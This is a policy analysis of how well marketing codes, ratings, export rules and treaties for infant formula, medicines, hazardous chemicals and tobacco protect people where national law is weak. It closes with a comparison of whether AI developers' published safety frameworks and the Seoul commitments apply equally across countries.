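Pakistan passed its law in 2002, but its broadcasting regulator did not use it to ban formula advertisements on television and radio until November 2026. The Express Tribune's *A shield for infant health* (2026) reports that bottle-feeding rose from 32% in 2006–07 to 48% in 2024. The unenforced law did not prevent this increase, though advertising may not have caused it.

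### Do these laws increase breastfeeding?

In countries whose laws are substantially aligned with the code, an average of 54% of babies are exclusively breastfed, compared with 24% in countries with no legal measures, according to WHO's *World Breastfeeding Week*. This comparison alone does not prove that a good law more than doubles breastfeeding.

The comparison doesn't show that, because the two groups of countries may have differed before any laws existed. If the first group had started at 52% and the second at 22%, both would have gained two percentage points and the laws would have added nothing. A government that cares enough to pass a strict law probably also trains midwives and pays for maternity leave. A strict law may also be easier to pass where few mothers buy formula and the industry is small. Some countries have no recent feeding data, which could distort the averages in either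 direction.

Newer research often has the same weakness. In *Implementation of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*, Ching, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for correlations between laws and formula consumption in 11 countries in East Asia and the Pacific. Such a study can show whether the two are correlated, but not whether one caused the other.

Following countries over time gives better evidence. *Breastfeeding Promotion, Support and Protection* reviewed programmes in six countries, five of which had passed laws between 1981 and 1997. It concluded that national codes had reduced the influence of formula companies, particularly in Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. But in the Philippines, which passed its law in 1986, exclusive breastfeeding fell when breastfeeding promotion declined and companies intensified their marketing. Campaigners then had to work hard to make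 the law more effective. In all five countries with laws, penalties for persistent offenders were very weak or missing.

These histories suggest that a law helps only if someone enforces it, but they can't show how much it helps, since several things changed at once in each country. Economists could get a better estimate with the method that Anttila-Hughes and colleagues used to study infant deaths, because countries passed their laws in different years and household surveys record how mothers fed their babies.

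### Who monitors the companies

For many years the main monitor was the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), an alliance of campaign groups that collects reports of breaches. Its documentation centre publishes a review of national laws and, according to Down To Earth, led IBFAN's work to help WHO and UNICEF prepare the 2016 status report. Campaigners' interest in finding breaches matters little when they score a law, because anyone can check the text, but it matters more when they count advertisements. Volunteers who report bad advertisements can prove that breaches occur, but not how common they are.

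NetCode, a monitoring network led by WHO and UNICEF, addressed this with a standard protocol in 2017. The protocol gives monitors common forms for recording promotions and labels, so that breaches recorded in Indonesia can be compared with those recorded in Germany. ATNI relied on IBFAN's reports for its first assessment in 2013 and has used the NetCode protocol since 2018. The Gates Foundation and the British government paid for ATNI's 2024 index, which appears to be the newest.

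The index rated 18 companies with about 76% of global sales. Half of a company's score usually came from its written policies and half from its marketing in up to five countries: China, Germany, Indonesia, the United States and Viet Nam. No company came close to full compliance. The Dutch company FrieslandCampina scored highest at 37%, with 64% for policy and 11% for marketing. Eight companies scored zero.

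ATNI recorded 1,614 breaches. Of these, 980 (61%) were online, 496 were faulty labels and 138 were in broadcast or print media. Nearly every label failed on at least one point. About 70% lacked the required statement about breastfeeding, and 85% made a health, nutrition or marketing claim.

The breach counts are more informative than the scores for practice. A company scored zero in any country where it had more than 20 breaches, so 21 breaches received the same score as the 148 that ATNI recorded for Danone in Indonesia. Small companies scored better simply because they had fewer products and advertisements. The American company Hain Celestial scored highest for practice, at 66%, although each of its five labels had about ten faults.

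ATNI judged companies against the Code rather than local law, so many of the 1,614 breaches may have been legal. They show what companies do when only soft law applies. ATNI also relied on online tools and outside databases instead of sending people into shops, and its label data was less complete for China, Indonesia and Viet Nam than for Germany and the United States, so it probably missed some breaches.

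The largest omission from the country studies is hospitals, where companies once sent saleswomen dressed as nurses. The studies covered public promotion and labels but not companies' dealings with health workers. A study by WHO, UNICEF and the advertising agency M&C Saatchi found that companies still gave health workers gifts, research funding and commission on sales (Taipei Times, 2022). A company could therefore improve its score by moving its marketing budget from Instagram to maternity wards.

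### Do companies behave worse in poorer countries?

ATNI found an average of about 77 breaches per company in Indonesia, 61 in China, 49 in Germany, 30 in Viet Nam and 25 in the United States. These averages don't follow national income, since Germany did worse than Viet Nam. But they combine different companies and products, so it is better to compare a single company across countries.

Nestlé had similar market shares in Germany (23%) and Indonesia (25%). ATNI's scorecard for the company, *BMS Index 2024* (2024), records four advertisements or promotions in Germany and 75 in Indonesia, including 21 television advertisements for growing-up milk. This double standard in advertising is what arbitrage would look like. But Indonesian parents may buy more growing-up milk than German parents, which would give Nestlé a reason to advertise it more in Indonesia even if the laws were identical.

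For labels, the difference was reversed. All 28 of Nestlé's German labels breached the Code, while four of its 13 Indonesian labels complied fully. Those four were the only labels ATNI passed of the 506 it checked across all companies. Two were for infant formula and two for follow-up formula, which Nestlé's policy covers in countries like Indonesia. That policy may therefore have given parents in Indonesia better labels than parents in Germany, at least on a few products.

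### Promotion of the products that laws leave out

Growing-up milk accounted for 893 of the 1,614 breaches. It dominates even more if labels are left aside and only advertisements and offers count:

| Product promoted | Promotions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infant formula | 42 | 4% |
| Follow-up formula | 80 | 7% |
| Growing-up milk | 733 | 66% |
| A brand, with no particular product | 263 | 24% |

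ATNI found no television, radio or print advertisements for infant formula. It attributes this pattern to stricter rules for infant and follow-up formula, which most national laws and company policies cover, while growing-up milk is often covered by neither.

A single survey cannot prove that companies moved their advertising to growing-up milk because of the rules. Growing-up milk is the industry's main hope for growth and already makes up almost 40% of sales, so companies would advertise it heavily anyway. But its share of promotions is much larger than its share of sales, which suggests that the rules had some effect.

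A comparison of China and the United States makes it more likely that law, and not only company policy, was responsible. Six of the 11 companies that ATNI studied in China had no known marketing policy, yet only 10 of the 457 promotions there were for infant formula. China's advertising law bans advertising baby milk as a replacement for breast milk. The United States has no law implementing the Code, and nine of the 11 American promotions for a particular product were for infant formula. But the American numbers are small, and American companies have less reason to promote a separate follow-up product because they sell infant formula for the whole first year.

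A law that covers only infant formula may still leave it heavily advertised. Companies often sell infant formula, follow-on formula and toddler milk under one brand in similar packaging, so an advertisement for toddler milk also promotes infant formula. Only FrieslandCampina had promised to make its packages clearly different. A rule for AI could fail in the same way if it covered chatbots for children but not a companion app with the same name and character.

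### Online marketing and the 2025 resolution

The 61% figure probably understates the shift to online marketing. ATNI monitored the internet for eight weeks and traditional media for six months, and found an average of about 120 promotions a week online and five a week in traditional media. The comparison is rough, because a television advertisement may run many times and an online post may reach few people. Even so, Pakistan's ban on television and radio advertisements would miss most promotions if companies there market formula as they do in these five countries.

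Digital marketing is also harder to police. Companies run baby clubs and parenting apps, sponsor influencers, and can show an advertisement only to women whose online activity suggests they are pregnant, so a regulator may never see it. The Pan American Health Organization warned in August 2026 that algorithms and AI were adding to the difficulty, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *PAHO Calls For Stronger Safeguards Against Digital Marketing That Undermines Breastfeeding*. AI could also help regulators, and ATNI suggests that ministries test software that searches for breaches online.

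In May 2025 the World Health Assembly responded with a resolution, *Regulating the digital marketing of breast-milk substitutes*. The Assembly asked governments to regulate online promotion, build systems to detect it and give their agencies enough power to act. It also recognised that national laws need to put specific legal duties on everyone involved, including influencers, and that marketing from abroad makes enforcement harder.

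The resolution states that "voluntary measures have proven ineffective or insufficient" for implementing the Code, a striking judgement from governments that have relied on a voluntary code for over 40 years. The guideline cited in support is about marketing food to children in general, so it is indirect evidence about formula. The resolution is also soft law. It calls for action "in accordance with national context and priorities", and WHO will not report on the results until 2028.

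### Stricter company rules for higher-risk countries

Nestlé and Danone go beyond local law in countries where formula is most dangerous. They identify these "higher-risk" countries using a definition from FTSE4Good, a stock market index of companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. A country qualifies if more than 10 in every 1,000 children die before age five, or if more than 2% of children under five are acutely malnourished. Nestlé once counted 152 such countries.

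| Product | Higher-risk countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Infant formula | Company policy bans advertising | Company policy bans advertising |
| Follow-up formula | Company policy bans advertising | Only local law applies |
| Growing-up milk | Only local law applies | Only local law applies |

Both companies exclude most formulas for special medical purposes from these bans. Between ATNI's 2021 and 2024 indexes, Nestlé extended its policy on infant formula from higher-risk countries to all countries.

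For follow-up formula, this policy is a double standard that favours poorer countries. Taking more care is reasonable where water is unclean and clinics are scarce. The policy is also evidence against the simplest account of arbitrage, in which a company promotes its products as hard as each country's law allows.

ATNI objects that the Code applies to every country and every type of formula. About 31% of both companies' sales of ordinary follow-up formula are in countries where their policies don't cover it. Medical formulas make up another 15% of Nestlé's infant formula sales. An advertisement can mislead a German mother about whether her baby needs the product, even if she has clean water.

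The threshold also works badly for countries near it. Suppose a country with little malnutrition reduces its child death rate from 11 to 9 per 1,000. Companies could then start advertising follow-up formula there, even if the rate in its poorest province was still 25. Classifying provinces instead of countries would help limit advertising on posters and in clinics, but not on television or social media.

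Company policies can also be weaker than the Code within the countries they cover. Danone, for example, allows its staff to give health workers inexpensive gifts on important cultural or religious occasions, and it may pay for health workers to attend conferences. Only one of the 18 companies, H&H, had banned all gifts to health workers, and ATNI found no system at H&H for making sure staff complied.

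### Pressure from investors

To stay in the FTSE4Good index, a formula company must meet the index's marketing criteria, so a failure can embarrass the company in front of shareholders. In 2011, Nestlé became the first formula company to qualify. It reported that the accounting firm PwC regularly checked its marketing in higher-risk countries against 104 criteria. Bureau Veritas also audited Nestlé in three countries a year against Nestlé's own policy.

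Nestlé says it has met the FTSE4Good criteria consistently since 2011. Yet in 2023 ATNI found 84 breaches by the company in Indonesia and 42 in Viet Nam, both of which have child death rates well above the threshold. Both can be true, because Nestlé's policy, which it describes as in line with the criteria, applies only up to the age of 12 months. Most of its promotions were for growing-up milk or for brands. A company can therefore pass a thorough audit against a narrower standard while doing what the Code was written to prevent.

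Investors can also misread the scores. B Lab, which certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards, cites Danone's first-place score of 68% in ATNI's 2021 index. In 2024 Danone scored less than half that. ATNI had changed its method and added countries, so the lower score is not evidence that Danone's marketing got worse.

### The European rule on exports

A home-country rule can protect customers whose own governments have passed no law. The European Community adopted one for formula in June 1992, *Directive 1992/52* (Council of the European Communities, 1992). Formula exported from the Community had to meet either its own composition rules or the world standards of the Codex Alimentarius, according to a summary in FAOLEX, a United Nations database of food and farming laws. The labels also had to be in an appropriate language.

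The directive covered only the formula's contents and label. For marketing abroad, the Community adopted only a resolution, which Baby Milk Action's *Governments should control their unethical corporations* reproduces. Under the resolution, foreign authorities could complain about a European manufacturer to the European Commission's local office, and the Commission would help look for a solution, but there was no provision for fines. A company could therefore export correctly labelled formula and still advertise it on television in a country with no law against such advertising.

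Because the rule applied only to exports, it also did not cover formula that European companies made in factories abroad. Osifo's Nigerian study showed the same gap in the American law on medicine labels.

The 1992 directive ended in July 2016. General EU food law still requires exported food to meet EU standards, but it allows exceptions if the importing country asks for them or has different rules. Baby Milk Action wants all large exporting countries to take responsibility for their companies' breaches of the Code. That would go much further than the directive, because it would cover marketing.

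### Which mechanisms have the best evidence

Enforced national law has the best evidence of changing what companies do. Advertising for infant formula has almost disappeared in China, even though many companies there have no policy of their own. The Philippine and Pakistani cases suggest that a law achieves little without enforcement. There is weaker evidence that such laws change how mothers feed their babies, and the gap between 54% and 24% adds little to it.

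Nestlé and FrieslandCampina both broadened their policies between the 2021 and 2024 public ratings indexes. The timing suggests that the ratings helped, but new laws or investor pressure could also explain the change. FTSE4Good has probably kept some companies' policies in place, though its criteria don't cover the products those companies now promote most.

There is less evidence that company policies work, because the companies with the best policies still had many breaches and it is hard to separate a policy's effect from that of local law. The 1992 directive set a binding standard, but it is unknown whether it made formula safer abroad. The Code and its resolutions have the weakest record where governments have not enacted them, although they gave national laws and ratings a standard.

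A programme that changes how hospitals care for new mothers has better evidence behind it than any of these mechanisms. WHO cites studies of 15,096 newborns in which it increased exclusive breastfeeding at six months by 45%. Limits on marketing may still be necessary, since a company that gives midwives gifts and commission can undo some of what the hospital taught them.

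## Codes and treaties for medicines and hazardous exports

Outsiders do much of the monitoring of the Code, which governments wrote. The international rules for medicines, hazardous chemicals and tobacco divide writing and monitoring differently, so they offer some evidence about which arrangements protect people where national law is weak.

| Mechanism | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
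|---|---|---|---|
| Drug industry's marketing code, 1981 | The industry | An industry panel, if someone complains | A published ruling |
| WHO's criteria for drug promotion, 1988 | Governments | Nobody, unless a country appoints someone | Nothing, unless national law provides for it |
| Doctors' letters to drug companies, from 1983 | Nobody; the doctors cite medical research | The doctors | Publication of the company's reply |
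| WHO's certificates for exported medicines, 1975 | Governments | The importing country's regulator | That country refuses the medicine |
| Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, 1998 | Governments, by treaty | Importing and exporting governments | The exporting government stops the shipment |
| Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, 2003 | Governments, by treaty | Each government | National penalties, where they exist |

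### The drug industry's own code

The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), the drug industry's worldwide body, introduced a marketing code in 1981. *Codes of Conduct and Voluntary Guidelines for Pharmaceutical Information*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report on drug labels, describes how IFPMA handled complaints. Its president, two vice-presidents and executive vice-president decided whether a company had broken the code. The code mentioned three independent reviewers, but IFPMA's executive director said it was not feasible for outsiders to review complaints. IFPMA relied on bad publicity to make companies follow the code, but did not widely distribute its reports on complaints.

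Between 1982 and 1991, IFPMA received 72 complaints covering 926 cases. It ruled that 56% were breaches, 21% were not, and 10% were invalid; the remaining 13% involved companies outside its member associations. It therefore upheld nearly three-quarters of the cases it judged on their merits, so the committee was willing to rule against its own industry. But complainants chose which advertisements to send, so these figures don't show how common breaches were.

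The number of cases also depended on how hard outsiders looked. Consumer groups brought 86% of them. Complainants filed 509 cases in 1987, when an international network of doctors called the Medical Lobby for Appropriate Marketing (MaLAM) sent in hundreds. In a later two-year period, complainants filed only 34. Marketing may have improved, or campaigners may have given up on the procedure, but IFPMA had no monitors of its own to find out which.

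Critics inside and outside the industry complained that the code was vague. It required information to meet "ethical standards and standards of good taste" without explaining either. Short "reminder" advertisements did not have to include full safety information, and MaLAM said IFPMA had accepted advertisements of more than 200 words as reminders. One activist thought the only unambiguous provision was the ban on calling a drug "safe" without qualification. In the year to August 1990, IFPMA cited six advertisements for using that word.

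IFPMA was slow to rule on complaints. In January 1987 MaLAM sent it 208, and seven months later received an interim reply on 165 of them. MaLAM sent 254 more in April and waited almost a year for an answer on 111 of those. IFPMA dismissed 42 of the 111 as repeats from the first batch, but MaLAM considered them continuing breaches. MaLAM was right if the advertisements were still running. IFPMA said that many of the 1987 complaints lacked documentation and that companies often corrected a problem before IFPMA ruled.

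The most serious weakness for poorer countries was that national decisions took precedence over the code. If an established regulator had approved a drug, IFPMA accepted the approval as adequate evidence that the drug worked. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Mintzes, 1998) describes how the drug company Organon used this rule in 1992, when MaLAM asked it to justify selling adrenochrome in Bangladesh as a drug to prevent and treat bleeding from small blood vessels. Organon's medical director answered that, under the IFPMA code, registration by the Bangladeshi authorities counted as adequate scientific evidence. A code with this rule can do little about regulatory arbitrage, because a company can comply by persuading a weak regulator to approve its drug.

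IFPMA still runs a complaints procedure. Experts from national industry associations now judge each case, and a second panel hears appeals. IFPMA publishes details when it finds a breach, and its website lists three cases, from Jordan and Egypt in 2013 and Japan in 2019. Current or former employees made all three complaints, perhaps because outsiders rarely see a company's sales incentives.

By comparison, the *Annual Report 2025* of PMCPA, which administers the British drug industry's code, records 161 rulings in one year. IFPMA mostly takes cases from places with no local code or suitable regulator, where people may be less likely to know that they can complain, so the higher British count does not necessarily mean that British companies behave worse.

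### WHO's ethical criteria

Campaigners wanted governments to write a code for medicines like the one for infant formula. In 1982 the consumer network Health Action International published its own draft, which would have required graphic symbols in advertisements for drugs that pregnant women should avoid. But at a conference in Nairobi in 1985, governments preferred national regulation with guidance from WHO. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (1985) attributed this partly to pressure on the United Nations from groups linked to the Reagan administration. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the formula code came during public outrage and covered a simpler subject.

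In 1988 the World Health Assembly endorsed a milder alternative, WHO's *Ethical criteria for medicinal drug promotion*. Under the criteria, companies should make reliable claims, should not leave out information if the omission could endanger health, and should not disguise promotion as education or science. The Assembly specified that the criteria "do not constitute legal obligations".

Mintzes concluded ten years later that regulators, health workers and companies seldom knew or used the criteria. Early results from a multi-country study, reported in 1996, had shown very little awareness of them, even among drug companies' sales staff, along with weak monitoring and a lack of sanctions. The criteria were meant to guide national laws, but a WHO official said around the same time that two-thirds of countries either had no laws on drug promotion or did not enforce them.

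The criteria were specific enough to check. According to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, consumer groups drew up a 25-item checklist from the criteria and a European directive, then used it to assess advertisements from 11 rich countries. Someone could have done the same in Pakistan or Peru, but the criteria made nobody responsible for it.

WHO's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad had a similar result. For *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, researchers questioned well-placed people in four rich countries four years after the code was adopted. Most said it had not significantly changed policy.

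### Letters from doctors

MaLAM began with what Peter Mansfield, an Australian medical student, saw in Bangladesh in 1981. Companies there were promoting anabolic steroids for children who grew slowly, and parents who had seen other children die would make great sacrifices to buy medicines. In *MaLAM, a medical lobby for appropriate marketing of pharmaceuticals*, Mansfield (1997) explains that he borrowed his method from Amnesty International's letter-writing campaigns. Each month from November 1983, MaLAM wrote to a drug company about a particular claim, summarised the research and asked the company to justify the claim or change it. Subscribers signed letters asking to see the reply. MaLAM started with 53 subscribers and had over 6,000 in more than 30 countries by 1997.

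MaLAM's first major success came in 1986, when it asked for evidence that a mixture of arsenic, strychnine, vitamins and alcohol relieved stress. The manufacturer, which was selling the mixture in Pakistan, immediately announced the product's withdrawal. By 1991 companies had promised to withdraw 11 drugs after receiving MaLAM's letters. One was a combination of two antibiotics, including chloramphenicol, that had been the best-selling non-prescription diarrhoea remedy in the Philippines.

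Mansfield (1991) reports that between July 1989 and June 1990, MaLAM asked eight companies for their best evidence on nine products. Companies promised improvements for five products, ranging from dropping a claim to withdrawing the drug. Abbott and Takeda did not reply. Others often sent poor evidence, which in some cases consisted of endorsements by their own staff.

A company's promise to withdraw a drug does not prove that the drug left the shops, and Mansfield acknowledges that it is often hard to tell how much MaLAM contributed. MaLAM also chose the claims most at odds with the research, which may have been the easiest to stop. One campaign opposed a drug that women in Pakistan were being encouraged to take to stop breastfeeding. MaLAM wrote to the manufacturer while an American group lobbied the FDA and a British activist complained to IFPMA. The company stopped promoting the drug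 for this purpose worldwide, but it is not known which form of pressure worked.

MaLAM was less effective in Australia. Companies there stopped using advertisements for seven of the 17 drugs it questioned between 1993 and 1996, but Mansfield found them less willing to make improvements because more profit was at stake and the scientific disputes were subtler. A company loses little by dropping a claim in a poor country, and a scandal there can embarrass it in its richest markets. Letters are therefore a promising way to stop double standards that earn a company little, but probably a weak one where profits are large.

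Volunteer campaigns also need funding. *MaLAM* (Mansfield and Lexchin, 1997) reports that the campaign lost its Australian government funding after a change of government in 1996 and then sent its letters only sporadically.

### Certificates for exported medicines

Since 1975, WHO has run a scheme that lets an importing country use the knowledge of a stronger regulator. If an American company applies to sell a painkiller in Thailand, the Thai regulator can ask for a certificate, which the company must request from the FDA. The FDA states whether it has approved the painkiller for sale in the United States, and if not, why not. It also confirms that it regularly inspects the factory.

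In 1988 WHO's members added a requirement to include copies of the label approved in the exporting country. If a drug's proposed Thai label omits a warning that appears on its American label, the Thai regulator can now see the omission and insist on the warning. A regulator with few staff could detect the kind of difference that Silverman spent years documenting.

By 1990, 129 countries had said they would use WHO's certification scheme for medicines, but the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1993 that many developing countries, particularly in Africa, were not using it well. Certificates were hard to obtain for medicines that came through brokers or were made in one country and packed in another. A regulator that asked for a certificate only when a medicine first arrived might never learn about warnings added later. WHO has since revised the scheme, so some of these problems may have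 eased.

A certificate also covers only the exporting country. One from Switzerland for clioquinol would have described the drug's status there, not the bans in Japan and the United States. WHO's monthly newsletter on regulators' decisions helped fill this gap. The FDA also had a procedure for warning foreign buyers when a medicine left the American market for safety reasons, but it could only ask the company to inform them because it had no legal power to require it.

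### Consent before export

The Rotterdam Convention gives the exporting government a duty to act. It began as a voluntary rule in a pesticide code that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) introduced after the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. Hough recounts that the chemical industry first opposed a binding version but accepted it in the early 1990s, after a campaign by the Pesticide Action Network. Governments adopted the convention in 1998 and it took effect in 2004, according to the Pacific environment agency SPREP. The reason for the convention, according to its secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (2015), is that countries that lack the means to monitor imports of hazardous chemicals are particularly vulnerable to them.

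The procedure starts when countries report that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical. A committee reviews the reports and recommends whether to add the chemical to the convention's list, and the member countries decide. FAO explains that every member then receives a guidance document and must state whether it will allow imports. Exporting countries must pass these decisions on to their companies and ensure that all shipments comply. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, points out that listing a chemical does not ban it. A country can still accept a pesticide that others have prohibited.

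The convention's consent procedure is stronger than a medicine certificate because the exporting country must help enforce the importing country's choice. The EU has done so through a binding regulation, which the European Commission (2022) reviewed. Exporting countries can also go further than the convention requires. Canada controlled exports of 63 substances or groups of substances, when the consent procedure covered 50 substances (Government of Canada, 2018).

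Requiring a government's consent is useful only if the government gives an informed answer. BRS Conventions (2025), the secretariat's news service, reported that Bolivia had yet to submit some import decisions more than 20 years after the treaty took effect. The country was also drafting a law that would include a system for registering industrial chemicals.

The evidence here on the Rotterdam Convention is only descriptive. Counts of listed chemicals and import decisions show that the procedure operates, but they don't measure whether it has reduced poisonings. Researchers could measure that by comparing poisonings in countries that refused a pesticide with poisonings in similar countries that accepted it.

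The procedure would also be hard to copy for chatbots, because customs officers would have no shipment to stop before people start using the product.

### Did the tobacco treaty reduce smoking?

The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control had bound 181 countries by 2019. It promotes tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places, health warnings and limits on advertising, but has no mechanism to force countries to adopt them.

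Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, looked for a change in cigarette consumption after governments adopted the treaty in 2003. They used data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. They projected consumption in two ways, first by extending the trend from before 2003 and then by using each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and they did not find with either method that the fall had sped up worldwide.

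The second method did find a difference between rich and poor countries. By 2013 the average adult in rich countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries was smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. If so, the treaty would have helped to cause regulatory arbitrage on a very large scale.

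But they had no data on where companies spent their marketing budgets, and they acknowledge that rising incomes had made cigarettes more affordable. The estimate for poorer countries also includes China, which has about a third of the world's smokers and buys most of its tobacco from state-owned companies, so part of the increase may have little to do with multinationals.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They left China out of their main analysis and compared smoking trends in 170 countries in the ten years before and after each one ratified the treaty. If the share of young people who smoke had been falling by 1% a year before ratification and fell by 2% a year afterwards, it would be about 10% lower after ten years than under the old trend, and this method would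 attribute the difference to the treaty.

Paraje and colleagues estimated that, ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than expected from the earlier trend. The plausible range is 0.4 to 47.6 million, so the effect could be very small. They estimated more precisely that the share of young people who smoked was 7.5% below trend (95% confidence interval 4.5% to 10.6%).

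The two studies differ even on which countries benefited. Paraje and colleagues found the largest improvement in low-income countries, where the share of young people who smoked was 37% below trend. In rich countries, that share was 11.5% above trend, though still falling. Both findings could be right, because the number of young smokers can fall while older smokers buy more cigarettes.

The data could also explain the disagreement. Paraje and colleagues used estimates that fill gaps between surveys with a statistical model, which can smooth out the sudden changes the method is meant to detect. Hoffman and colleagues had used a new set of consumption figures for this reason. But Paraje and colleagues got similar results when they used only the 65 countries with the most surveys. They also objected that Hoffman and colleagues had used 2003 as the date for every country, although most ratified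 later. That objection is weaker, because Hoffman and colleagues also ran their analysis with each country's own date and got similar results.

Nearly every country joined the treaty, so neither study had a good comparison group, and its effect is difficult to separate from other changes in the same years. Paraje and colleagues write that the treaty "led to" the improvement, but a comparison of trends cannot establish causation.

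The evidence for national measures is more consistent. Paraje and colleagues found youth smoking 22% below trend in the 23 countries where tax rose by at least 10 percentage points as a share of the price of cigarettes, and 7% below trend elsewhere. In *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention*, Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017) examined five measures, including high taxes and complete advertising bans, in 126 countries. After adjusting for region, income and treaty membership, they found that each fully adopted measure was associated with a further fall of 0.94 percentage points in smoking rates between 2005 and 2015.

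Few countries had gone that far. Between 2007 and 2014, the 126 countries added a net 100 full measures, about 0.8 each, and in 2014, 51 of them had none of the five measures fully in place. Even if the whole association was causal, the added measures would explain only about 0.75 points of the average 2.55-point fall in smoking. If countries mostly haven't carried out a treaty, its effect could easily be too small to detect, even if its recommendations work.

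*Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* reports that only Africa and South-East Asia were expected to meet WHO's target of cutting smoking by 30% between 2010 and 2025, while the forecast for Europe was a 17% cut. These later figures do not suggest that poorer regions have fared worst. Tobacco companies may still have moved their marketing there, but if so, it did not prevent large falls in smoking.

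A treaty can also help a country defend its regulations in legal disputes, a benefit that smoking figures don't measure. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how Uruguay relied on the convention to defend one of its tobacco measures. A small country may be more willing to regulate a multinational if it can show a court that it is carrying out an international obligation.

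### Which features go with change

The evidence of measurable change is strongest for binding national laws, as it was for infant formula. But governments that raised tobacco taxes sharply may have been more determined to reduce smoking in other ways. Whether countries pass and enforce their own laws matters more than whether a treaty binds them.

The evidence for outside monitoring and publicity is weaker but still useful. Several companies changed their marketing soon after MaLAM wrote to them, without a new law. But there was no comparison group of similar drugs that MaLAM had not written about. Publishing companies' names was only one part of the pressure, so its separate effect is unknown.

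Requiring the importing country's consent remains promising but unproven. It gives the importing government information it could not easily gather itself, and the Rotterdam Convention also obliges the exporting country to respect that government's decision. This suits a country with a small regulator better than a voluntary marketing code does, provided someone there has the time and expertise to decide what to refuse.

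## Where AI safety commitments apply, according to their texts

A company's promise about an AI model can cover everyone who uses it or only people in certain countries. Promises about catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon, mostly cover everyone, while promises to consumers about privacy, refunds and redress more often depend on where the user lives.

### Company frameworks for catastrophic misuse

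Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for such abilities, compares twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require new safeguards. A threshold depends on what the model can do, so it normally applies wherever the user is.

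The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates from July 2026. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises content filters, access controls and continual testing for ways around them. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover "all publicly deployed models", which would include a model sold only in Nigeria.

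Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the next threshold, "Critical", for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this ability required stronger safeguards.

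None of the five companies appears to exempt countries with weak laws from its safety commitments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of advanced models "a global public good" and promises to assess a new model before its first release outside the company. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to particular attacks. In its August 2025 framework, xAI limits itself to answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests.

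Self-interest could explain this. If Marlow's chatbot helps someone in Sudland build a biological weapon, the victims may live in Norland, where Marlow faces lawsuits and angry regulators. The expected cost of omitting the safeguard (e in the earlier inequality) is therefore high wherever the user is. But if the chatbot gives a teenager in Sudland bad advice, most of the harm stays in Sudland.

Engineering is a weaker explanation, because some of these safeguards are filters that run separately from the model, so a company could switch them off by location. The savings might be large, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A company would have a strong reason to drop such a safeguard in half its markets if it could do so without endangering itself.

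### Gaps in the worldwide promises

A framework that applies everywhere can still let a company test a model on some people before others. Google may skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. Meta may first release a model to a limited percentage of users, which it calls a "controlled deployment". It promises only a preliminary assessment before doing so, and only if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones. If that assessment reveals a materially higher risk, Meta must add safeguards before it continues. The full report comes with the general release.

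Meta's definition of a controlled deployment does not require the first users to come from several countries. In October 2017 the company, then called Facebook, ran a different kind of test when it moved posts from news organisations and other pages out of the main feed in Sri Lanka, Guatemala, Bolivia, Cambodia, Serbia and Slovakia. Local publishers lost much of their audience, and Facebook ended the test the following March. The test shows that a company can try out a change on whole countries that have little influence over the company, though lax law can't fully explain the choice of countries, because Slovakia is in the EU.

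Google also considers "the scope of the deployment" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is reasonable, since fewer users usually means fewer chances of misuse. But it could also make a launch in one small country easier to approve than a worldwide one, even though each user there would use the same model.

Because these promises apply everywhere, a company that weakens one weakens it in every country. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version of the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with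 the weakest protections would set the pace.

Companies, like governments, can end up in a race to the bottom. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors. The protection of its users, wherever they live, therefore depends partly on what those competitors do.

### The promises made in Seoul and New Delhi

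At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Anthropic still lists the Seoul commitments alongside its own policies.

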